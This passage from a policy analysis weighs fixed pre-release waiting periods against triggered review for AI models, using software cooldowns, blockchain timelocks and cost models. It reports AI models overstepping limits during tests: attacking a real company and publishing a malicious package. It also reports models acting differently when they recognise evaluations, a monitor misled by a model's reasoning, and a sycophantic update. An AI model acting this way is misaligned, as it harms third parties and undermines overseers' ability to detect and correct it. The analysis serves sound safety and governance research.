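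Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds back each new version while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that a queue is the more correct design but thinks it would be harder to introduce because registries would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip it.

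A mandatory wait before an AI model's release would work like an upload queue, because no customer would get the model early. Nobody could free-ride on early users, but there would also be no early users to find problems by accident, so only people with special access could find them during the wait. A company that kept using its old model for two weeks after a new one came out would be closer to a cooldown. This might protect the company from a faulty model, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a criminal who starts using the new model on the first day.

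### Security fixes and the wait

A cooldown delays fixes as well as attacks. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw in a package, waiting seven days to install the fix leaves users exposed for another week.

Most tools therefore allow exemptions. Dependabot applies no wait to security updates and also switches off any cooldown in pnpm or Yarn that would block them. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a published security warning. Cargo instead lets a programmer request a specific new version by number, so there is no permanent list of exempt packages to clean up later.

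An automatic exemption depends on someone labelling the new version as a security fix. If an author repairs a flaw without publishing a warning, users wait the full seven days. Insanitybit also points out that an attacker could publish a malicious version and then report a flaw in the previous one, so that people hurry to install the "fix". The malicious version would then reach users sooner than it would without the exemption.

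Attackers can also avoid a waiting period by redirecting existing version labels to malicious code, as they did in the Trivy attack, which Schneider explains in *Dependency cooldowns*. A tool that checked only the label's age would have treated the malicious code as an old version. PyPI has closed a similar loophole by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). A waiting period for AI models would need to apply to the exact weights, because a developer can release a new model under an old name.

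### Timelocks: Compound and Beanstalk

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People who hold a service's tokens vote on changes to its program. A timelock delays an approved change for a set time, giving users time to inspect it and withdraw their money if they don't like it.

A waiting period can delay the repair of an honest mistake. On 29 September 2021, the lending service Compound adjusted the tokens it paid users as rewards, after a vote of 729,781 to zero. The new code had a bug that let some users claim far too many tokens. Any repair had to go through the same process as the original change, which took at least seven days, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

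Within hours, someone proposed switching off the rewards temporarily, and voters backed it. But the proposal's author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on Compound. A better repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. Compound (2021) reported that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens and still held about 200,000, worth about $60 million at roughly $300 each.

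The delay was clearly expensive, though it also gave people time to notice that the first repair would have caused new damage. The original bug weakens the case for waiting more than the expense does, because nobody found it in time even though the process was designed for public review and anyone could have spotted it.

Beanstalk, which ran a digital currency meant to stay close to one dollar, had the opposite problem. Changes normally had to go through a full voting period. But Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that an emergency route let a change take effect after only 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. In April 2022 an attacker proposed a change that would hand over the service's funds, waited a day, and briefly borrowed enough money to control the vote. The attacker stole $182 million, according to Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in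 crypto* (2022).

The proposal was public for those 24 hours, but nobody stopped it. With several more days, someone might have recognised the attack, though Compound's bug shows that they might not have. An earlier audit of Beanstalk by the security firm Omniscia hadn't prevented the attack either. Omniscia said the attacker exploited code that differed from the code it had examined, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Beanstalk's developers disputed that account.

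Compound needed a faster way to stop a faulty program, but an emergency power can be much narrower than Beanstalk's power to make almost any change quickly. If someone at Compound had been able to pause the rewards at once, but not to install new code, most of the loss might have been avoidable. Beanstalk later adopted a power of this kind through Beanstalk DAO's *BIP-46*, in which voters approved paying a monitoring firm that could automatically disable parts of the program when it detected an attack.

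An AI rule could make the same distinction. A developer should be able to withdraw a model or tighten its filters immediately, but should have to wait before giving users a more capable model, even if it describes the new model as a security fix. This is because a mistaken emergency release might be impossible to undo, while a mistaken withdrawal would interrupt customers' work for a few hours or days.

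### Who can inspect a private model

Cooldowns work when someone other than the person waiting can inspect the new version. Anyone can download an npm package, compare it with the previous version and report what they find. Security firms compete to do this first, and the registry can then remove the package for everyone.

If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, only its staff and the outside testers it lets in, perhaps including a government team, could look for faults during a 30-day wait. Publishing the weights would let everyone inspect the model, but that is the irreversible step the wait is supposed to delay.

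The number of inspectors can matter more than the number of days. Suppose 20 security firms examine a software package, and each has a 20% chance of finding the fault on the first day. If their chances are independent, at least one firm finds it about 99% of the time. With only two firms, the chance is 36%. More days would help the two firms only if they kept trying new methods, since repeating the same tests would mostly miss the same faults.

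Models are also harder to inspect than packages. A malicious package often differs from the previous version by a few suspicious lines, which a scanner can find in seconds. Nobody can inspect a model's weights that way, so testers have to run the model and try to provoke bad behaviour. The 3.1-hour median for malicious packages is therefore not evidence that 14 or 30 days is long enough for a model.

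To get closer to the conditions that make cooldowns work, a law could require the developer to let several independent teams use the model from the first day of the wait. The teams should use different methods, and someone other than the developer should choose some of the teams. They would also need a reason to look hard, such as a reward for each serious fault they find.

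## How reliably a model's dangers are judged before release

Triggered review of AI models usually depends on either training compute or the capability thresholds in developers' own safety policies. A developer can calculate the compute before anyone tests the model, but deciding whether the model has reached a capability threshold requires tests and considerable judgement.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

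Developers commonly estimate training compute with this formula:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would be just over the threshold, though probably not much more dangerous. The advantage of counting operations is that an auditor can check the total against the developer's records, and the developer can't lower it by testing the model badly.

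Capability thresholds are closer to the actual danger but harder to apply. Under the policy METR quotes, OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach the higher "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a "High" model and while developing a "Critical" one.

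Developers combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is above or below such a line. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate some of the work itself, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Assessors then have to decide whether the help was "meaningful". If novices with the model did 20% better than those without it, two honest assessors could disagree about which side of the line the model belongs on.

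*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the policies rely on words like "severe" without defining how to measure them. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. The scores cover only the written policies, and some companies may test more carefully than they promise. But vague wording lets an assessor with a stake in the result choose a convenient answer, as Boeing could when it rated its flight software.

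The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for an update, such as old tests becoming too easy, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model is below the threshold only because the threshold changed.

### Low risk, but weak evidence

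Anthropic concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its July models was low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they hide from testers and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring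 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the assessment was probably correct, but this is not very reassuring. Limited capability protects people less with each new model, and evaluators can't tell when that protection is gone if their method might produce a "low" rating even when the risk is high. METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in Anthropic's February report, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk from automated research.

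The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they published 97 days after the July date the report covers. A 90-day wait from that date would have ended a week before they published. METR had much deeper access for its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but it says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted still had several plausible interpretations. More time would not necessarily have settled which was right.

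Nobody knows how often a dangerous model is judged safe, because there have been few frontier models and a dangerous one may not cause a catastrophe even if released. Ten releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 26% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the underlying science is too immature for outside evaluators to simply verify that a model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their conclusions. A waiting period would help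 those scientists only if the evidence were published at the start.

### When a model recognises a test

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate the danger.

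This makes even good results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in tests than Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two explanations: better training, and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

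Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, so the results may overstate the harm these models would do to real targets. Repeating the same exercise for another 30 days would not remove either distortion. Comparing the results with records of real, monitored use would be more useful.

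### What testers find with more time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had about six months with GPT-4, and that one of them said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a newer OpenAI model, had less than a week. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is probably true for questions with a known answer, but automation is less likely to help with dangers that testers have to think of first. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests this, though it is one person's recollection.

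Short tests can also end without a clear answer. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well on the tasks for METR to set a limit. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks, so extra time before release would have helped only if someone had used it to develop them. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information from Anthropic.

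Broader assessments take longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a four-week assessment window. That would nearly fill a 30-day waiting period and exceed a 14-day one, although assessing a single company might be quicker.

More time might have changed which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of breaking rules to finish it, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Two extra weeks would have allowed more repetitions of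 the tests, which could have shown whether the small difference was real.

### The Claude incidents

In 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems during four sets of hacking tests, and nobody noticed for weeks or months. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

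Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic found all three the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

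Anthropic took about three months to find an incident that one day of searching could reveal, even though the evidence was in the test records from the beginning. The first three incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, so reading a random 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. An automated search of all the records found them quickly. A 14-day wait with a compulsory search would probably have worked better than a 90-day wait without one.

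Understanding the incidents took longer. On 30 July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By early September, after about six weeks of further work, it had concluded that the models were misaligned because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A 30-day wait that started when Anthropic found the incidents would probably have ended while the company still held its first view.

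AISI found similar behaviour in tests where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten runs have about a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. AISI published its report on 4 August, eight weeks after the model's release, but the tests would not have needed that long.

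Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. This probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke the model. But it suggests that Anthropic missed the problem more because it lacked the right test than because it lacked time.

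A wait before release would not have prevented these break-ins, since they happened during testing. Anthropic's 14-day wait on using new models for research would not have prevented them either, because it exempts safety and security work. A longer testing period could lead to more break-ins unless developers isolate their tests properly. This is a good reason to require secure test systems before the waiting period starts.

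### Faults that appear only in wide use

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them even when their ideas were harmful. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The model had done well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the model anyway. A longer trial of the same kind might have missed the problem again, because people often like flattering answers. Two more weeks could have helped if the company had used them to measure the behaviour that made the testers uneasy, though millions of users recognised the problem much faster.

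Wide use is especially good at revealing rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in ten million conversations, and a developer's staff have 100,000 conversations a day with the model. The chance that the fault appears at least once is about 13% in 14 days, 26% in 30 days and 59% in 90 days. If the public has ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about once a day, though someone still has to notice it.

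Within about six weeks, monitored staff use of Mythos Preview revealed problems that the 24-hour check had missed, though Anthropic has not said on which day it found each one.

However, the monitoring has to work. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of Mythos 5's PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It had classified everything as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A developer could therefore monitor thousands of users during a waiting period and still miss a fault because its monitor relied on the model's explanation.

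Some faults remain hidden even when a model is widely used. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic missed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. A user who gets past a broken filter has little reason to report it. Waiting 90 days would not reveal such a gap unless someone tested the filter directly.

### New tools around an old model

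A model can also become more capable after release without any change to its parameters, because users connect it to new tools. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. By the end of that month, an outside programmer had published Auto-GPT, a program that let the model break a goal into steps and work through them with little human help, though unreliably.

Testers can anticipate some of this. Outside evaluators had tried GPT-4 in a similar loop before its release. But only seven of the twelve company policies METR compared commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. No test team can try everything that thousands of programmers will build over the next year, so a fixed wait helps little with tools that nobody has invented yet. For this reason, Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep checking their safeguards after release, even if the model stays the same.

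The practical effect of a model's hacking abilities can remain unclear for months after it is announced. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A few weeks of private testing could probably establish the jump in exploiting flaws. The practical gain in finding them also depends on how security teams use the model and what they could already find without it, so even 90 days might not be enough to measure it. Companies using the model may have known more than the public evidence showed.

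### How many days would have been enough?

The last column of this table contains rough judgements about private testing before release, not measurements.

| What people found late | How long it took | Would 14, 30 or 90 days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Some dangerous capabilities of GPT-4 | About two months of testing | Probably only 90 |
| Flattery in the GPT-4o update | Three days of public use | Perhaps 14, with a test for flattery |
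| Break-ins by Opus 4.7 and an early Opus 4.6 | About three and seven months | 14, with a search of the test records; perhaps not even 90 without one |
| Mythos 5's recklessness in AISI's tests | Public eight weeks after release | 14, with the right kind of test |
| Rare misbehaviour by Mythos Preview | Up to six weeks of internal use | Perhaps 30 and probably 90, with wide monitored use |
| Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding software flaws | Still unclear after two months | Perhaps not even 90 |

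These cases don't support any particular number of days. Like the figures for software attacks, they leave out faults that nobody has found yet.

No published dataset appears to measure how many faults testers find for each extra day of waiting. Developers could build one fairly easily by recording when testing started, how many people had access, and when and how someone first noticed each serious fault. After perhaps 20 models, researchers could see whether discoveries become rare after two weeks or continue for months. Anthropic has promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond what its system cards contain, and could start by including those dates.

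## When a wait for every model beats a review of some

To compare a fixed wait with triggered review, suppose both delay a model by the same number of days, but triggered review applies only to models that the first assessment, or screen, flags as dangerous. Suppose also that developers would build the same models under either rule, although in practice they might not.

### The cost of each rule

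| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of models that are dangerous | 2% |
| H | Harm from releasing one dangerous model | $50 billion |
| T | Length of the wait | 30 days |
| c | Cost of delaying one model by one day | $5 million |
| d | Share of the harm that the wait prevents | 30% |
| s | Sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that the screen flags | Varies |
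| f | False-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that the screen flags | 10% |

These values are invented. A d of 30% could mean that testers find half the dangers during the wait, and developers then fix or withhold the model in 60% of those cases.

With no rule at all, the expected harm from each model is pH, which is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. Under a fixed wait, the expected cost per model is:

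cT + pH(1 − d)

In the example, that is $150 million for the delay plus $700 million of remaining harm, or $850 million.

Under triggered review, only the flagged models wait, so the expected cost per model is:

cT[ps + (1 − p)f] + pH(1 − sd)

If the screen catches 70% of dangerous models, about 11% of all models have to wait. The average delay cost falls to $17 million per model and the remaining harm is $790 million, so triggered review costs $807 million in total, $43 million less than the fixed wait. If the screen catches only 40% of dangerous models, triggered review costs $896 million, $46 million more than the fixed wait.

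Subtracting one cost from the other shows that the fixed wait is cheaper when:

pHd(1 − s) > cT[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The left side is the harm the fixed wait prevents from dangerous models that the screen misses. The right side is the loss from delaying all the models that the screen passes. Flagged models don't affect the comparison because they wait under both rules. In the example, the two sides are equal when s is about 0.55, so the fixed wait is better only if the screen misses more than about 45% of dangerous models.

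The same condition applies to a single model that has passed the screen. If the screen catches 40% of dangerous models, about 1.3% of the models it passes are dangerous. Holding any one of the passed models for 30 days prevents about $201 million of expected harm and costs $150 million. If the screen catches 70%, the dangerous share falls to about 0.7%, and the same $150 million wait prevents about $101 million of expected harm.

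The result depends heavily on p, the share of models that are dangerous. If p is 1% instead of 2%, the fixed wait is better only when the screen catches fewer than 10% of the dangerous models. If p is 4%, the fixed wait is better whenever the screen catches fewer than about 78% of them. Because nobody can estimate p to within a factor of two, lawmakers can't use the algebra to choose a rule, and it is more useful for finding out which facts matter.

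### When the wait misses what the tests missed

A wait may work less well on dangerous models that the screen missed than on those it flagged, because whatever hid a danger from the screen, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, may also hide it during the wait. So far, the example has assumed that a wait works equally well on both, which may be too optimistic.

In the condition above, let m, the share of harm from missed models that the wait prevents, replace d. If m is only 10%, the wait prevents just $100 million of harm per model even when the screen misses every dangerous model. Delaying the models that passed costs at least $132 million, so the fixed wait never beats triggered review at this value of m.

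| Share of dangerous models the screen catches | Share of harm from missed models the wait must prevent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 85% | 89% |
| 90% | Impossible, since it would have to exceed 100% |

Even if the screen and the wait both work fairly well, the wait can mostly prevent harm from models that the screen would catch anyway. Suppose half of the dangerous models have obvious faults and half have hidden ones. The screen catches 80% of the models with obvious faults and 20% of those with hidden faults, or half of the dangerous models overall. The wait prevents 50% of the harm from obvious faults and 10% of the harm from hidden ones, or 30% overall. But four-fifths of the models that the screen misses have hidden faults, so the wait prevents only 18% of the harm from those models. This is below the 27% in the table, so triggered review beats a wait for every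 model.

Now suppose the wait is better at finding faults that the screen tends to miss, and prevents 10% of the harm from obvious faults and 50% of the harm from hidden ones. It still prevents 30% of the harm overall, but now 42% of the harm from models the screen misses, so the fixed wait is clearly better. The choice therefore depends on whether waiting reveals faults that tests miss.

The evidence on Claude models is mixed. Monitored use revealed faults in Mythos Preview that a one-day check had missed, but Anthropic missed Mythos 5's recklessness mostly because it lacked the right test. A regulator can make a wait more likely to reveal faults the screen missed by requiring testers to use different methods during the wait.

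For someone who expects a catastrophe, the wait has to find much less to be worthwhile. If a dangerous model would do $5 trillion of harm and the screen catches half of such models, the fixed wait is cheaper as long as it prevents at least 0.3% of the harm from the models the screen misses. But someone with that view should probably want a stronger safeguard than a 30-day wait.

The example may also understate the benefit of triggered review, because reviewers can do more than delay a flagged model. Suppose a review prevents 90% of the harm from flagged models, while a wait prevents 30% of the harm from all dangerous ones. If both take 30 days, triggered review leads to smaller total losses as long as the screen catches more than about 18% of dangerous models.

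### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance how fast people may drive, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically take more effort to write but standards tend to take more effort to apply. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

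A 30-day wait is easy to apply because a developer needs only a calendar. Applying a rule that holds back any model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon requires experts, who may disagree. But the saving from skipping expert review is a weak reason to choose a fixed wait for frontier models. If a fixed wait saved $10 million per model in screening, the break-even sensitivity in the first example would rise only from about 0.55 to 0.59. Developers would probably run most of the tests anyway, which would reduce the saving.

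Kaplow also distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is. Triggered review need not rely on a vague standard, because lawmakers could publish the exact tests and pass marks in advance. Developers would then know which tests their models had to pass, and harmless models would not have to wait. But nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of, whereas people may notice such a danger during a wait.

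### Waiting before an irreversible decision

Waiting is more valuable when a decision can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. If the owner may learn more about the consequences later, building now has a hidden drawback, because it removes the chance to use that information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value. The OECD explains that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, so waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody can learn anything in the meantime.

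Suppose a company is about to publish a model's weights. The first 30 days of use are worth $150 million. After that, the model is worth another $5 billion if it is safe, but there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous and does $50 billion of harm. Publishing today is worth $4.05 billion on average. Waiting 30 days is worth $4.9 billion if the wait would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and $3.9 billion if it would reveal nothing. The difference, $1 billion, is the quasi-option value.

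If the wait would reveal 30% of dangers, its quasi-option value (pHd in the formulas above) is $300 million. Waiting costs $150 million, so the company should wait. If the wait would reveal only 10% of dangers, its value is $100 million, and the company should publish the weights immediately, even though it can't take them back. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct misunderstandings of the idea. They stress that irreversibility is a reason to lower the estimated benefits of going ahead, but doesn't always rule it out.

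Waiting before release is worth less if the company keeps the model on its own servers, because it can still act on much of what it learns after release. A fixed wait is therefore easier to justify for published weights than for a hosted model with good monitoring.

Fisher and Hanemann also ask whether people can learn without going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains enough oil, but biologists can study the environmental damage without any drilling. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for doing at least some of the activity is stronger. How much they need to do then matters, since they may learn as much from a few wells as from a whole oilfield.

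### Economic models of AI release

Economists have reached different conclusions about delaying AI, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, regardless of how many industries use the technology.

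"Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that industries should gradually adopt a new technology that could cause a disaster. One example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, an average of 20 years before it does, and a 50% chance that an industry can't switch back to its old technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Companies left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

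This is a much better argument for spreading adoption over decades than for a 30-day wait. With the same numbers, 30 days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one only from 20% to about 19.9%. Acemoglu and Lensman do support one kind of fixed wait, in which a regulator bars the industries that could do the most harm from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, but the regulator has to know roughly which industries those are.

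Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 20 per period if it is harmful, and a planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If nobody can learn whether AI is harmful, the planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 5%. If wide use would reveal the harm and the planner could then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 9%.

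When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes a planner who expects AI to be beneficial more cautious, but it can lead one who expects it to be harmful to try it on a small scale. A regulator choosing a wait would need to know how much people could learn in a lab and how much only from real use, which Gans does not estimate. If only millions of users can reveal a fault, as with the flattery in GPT-4o, a wait before release mostly postpones the discovery.

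*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also models disagreement between developers and regulators. Developers in the model are more optimistic than society about how much AI will harm others, and regulators can't observe how optimistic they are. A tax equal to the actual damage doesn't deter optimistic developers enough, because they expect to do little damage and so pay little tax. A tax that depended on each developer's beliefs could work, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

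The best policy in the model has two stages. If the expected harm to others is low enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise the developer must first test the AI model on a limited number of users, and the regulator then decides whether to allow a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues give the restricted release of Mythos as a real example of this kind of test, though Anthropic did it voluntarily.

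This two-stage policy is a form of triggered review, but the paper doesn't show that triggered review beats a fixed wait when the screen is unreliable. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's own beliefs about risk, so the regulator in their analysis can't misjudge the risk and approve a dangerous AI model, which is the mistake a fixed wait is supposed to guard against.

Their model is also less useful for published weights. If a first release is irreversible, the regulator in their model allows AI models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. A real regulator would also have the option of a trial in which the developer runs the AI model on its own servers before it publishes the weights.

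### Benefits lost during the wait

The daily cost c should include the developer's lost sales and the benefits that users lose. Suppose people defending computer systems would use a new model to prevent $10 million of damage a day. If the wait delays their access too, the cost of 30 days rises from $150 million to $450 million. That exceeds the $300 million of harm the wait prevents in the first example, so no rule would be better than a fixed wait.

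If nobody can use a model during the waiting period, defenders also get no head start on attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a defender and an attacker after an AI company decides who gets a new model and when. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working attack. In this race, giving the model to the defender first produces better results than releasing it to both at once or withholding it from both. Before any public release of Mythos Preview, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

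Landolt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities with a panel of language models, so their numbers are rough. They also assume that the attacker stays a generation behind during the defender's head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption, because a state or a criminal group may steal the model or find a comparable one. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

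In Commey's model, a head start works only if the chosen defenders finish installing protection before the public release and before attackers get a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per day and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance of success in a window of T days is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Suppose defenders need 30 days on average, and attackers need a little over a year, which is Commey's baseline assumption. A 14-day head start works about 37% of the time, a 30-day head start 61% and a 90-day head start 89%. If attackers need only three months on average, a 90-day head start works about 74% of the time. A law could therefore let vetted defenders use a model from the first day of the wait, although each new user makes theft or a leak more likely.

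Waiting can be dangerous as well as expensive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a term for the risk a developer runs while it pauses to learn, since a powerful model already exists during the pause. In the paper's simplest case, it is best to do an extra period of safety research as early as possible, because the knowledge protects every later model. Doing it later is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early knowledge would have become outdated. Even then, the developer runs more risk in the meantime.

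In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom concludes that if only people who already exist count, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This is a strong argument against long delays if one accepts that restriction, but a catastrophe would be a much greater loss if future generations also count. Even when only existing people count, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause could resemble a fixed wait, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

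### Combining the rules

Lawmakers could require a short wait for every model and a longer one for flagged models. To compare this with the simpler rules, suppose the screen catches half of the dangerous models, and a 14-day wait prevents 20% of the harm, a 30-day wait 30% and a 90-day wait 50%. The middle column of this table assumes waiting works equally well on models the screen missed, and the last column assumes it works a third as well. The other values are the same as in the first example.

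| Rule | Cost per model if waiting works equally well on missed models | Cost per model if it works a third as well |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 30 days for every model | $850 million | $950 million |
| 30 days for flagged models only | $866 million | $866 million |
| 90 days for flagged models only | $799 million | $799 million |
| 14 days for every model, 90 for flagged ones | $761 million | $828 million |
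| 90 days for flagged models and a random tenth of the others | $814 million | $830 million |

Combining a 14-day minimum wait for every model with a hold on flagged models is the cheapest option if waiting works as well on the models the review misses as on those it flags. If it works only a third as well on missed models, lawmakers should drop the minimum and hold only the flagged models. The 14-day minimum is worthwhile if it prevents at least 12.5% of the harm from missed models. A 30-day minimum would have to prevent more than twice that share.

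A short minimum wait makes sense only if the early days reveal more than the later ones. In this example, an extra day is worthwhile if it prevents at least another 0.9% of the original harm from missed models. If every day prevented the same share, and that share were more than 0.9%, there would be no reason to stop at 14 days.

Random audits look worse in the table because most of the extra models they hold are harmless. They would also be slow to show how often the screen is wrong, because only about 1.1% of the models that pass it in this example are dangerous. A regulator that audited one passing model a year would take about 90 years, on average, to find a dangerous one, though it might find lesser faults sooner.

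The regulator could measure the screen in months instead of decades by planting known faults in test versions of models and counting how many the assessors find. If they found 14 out of 20, the regulator could estimate the screen's sensitivity at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. That interval is wide, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

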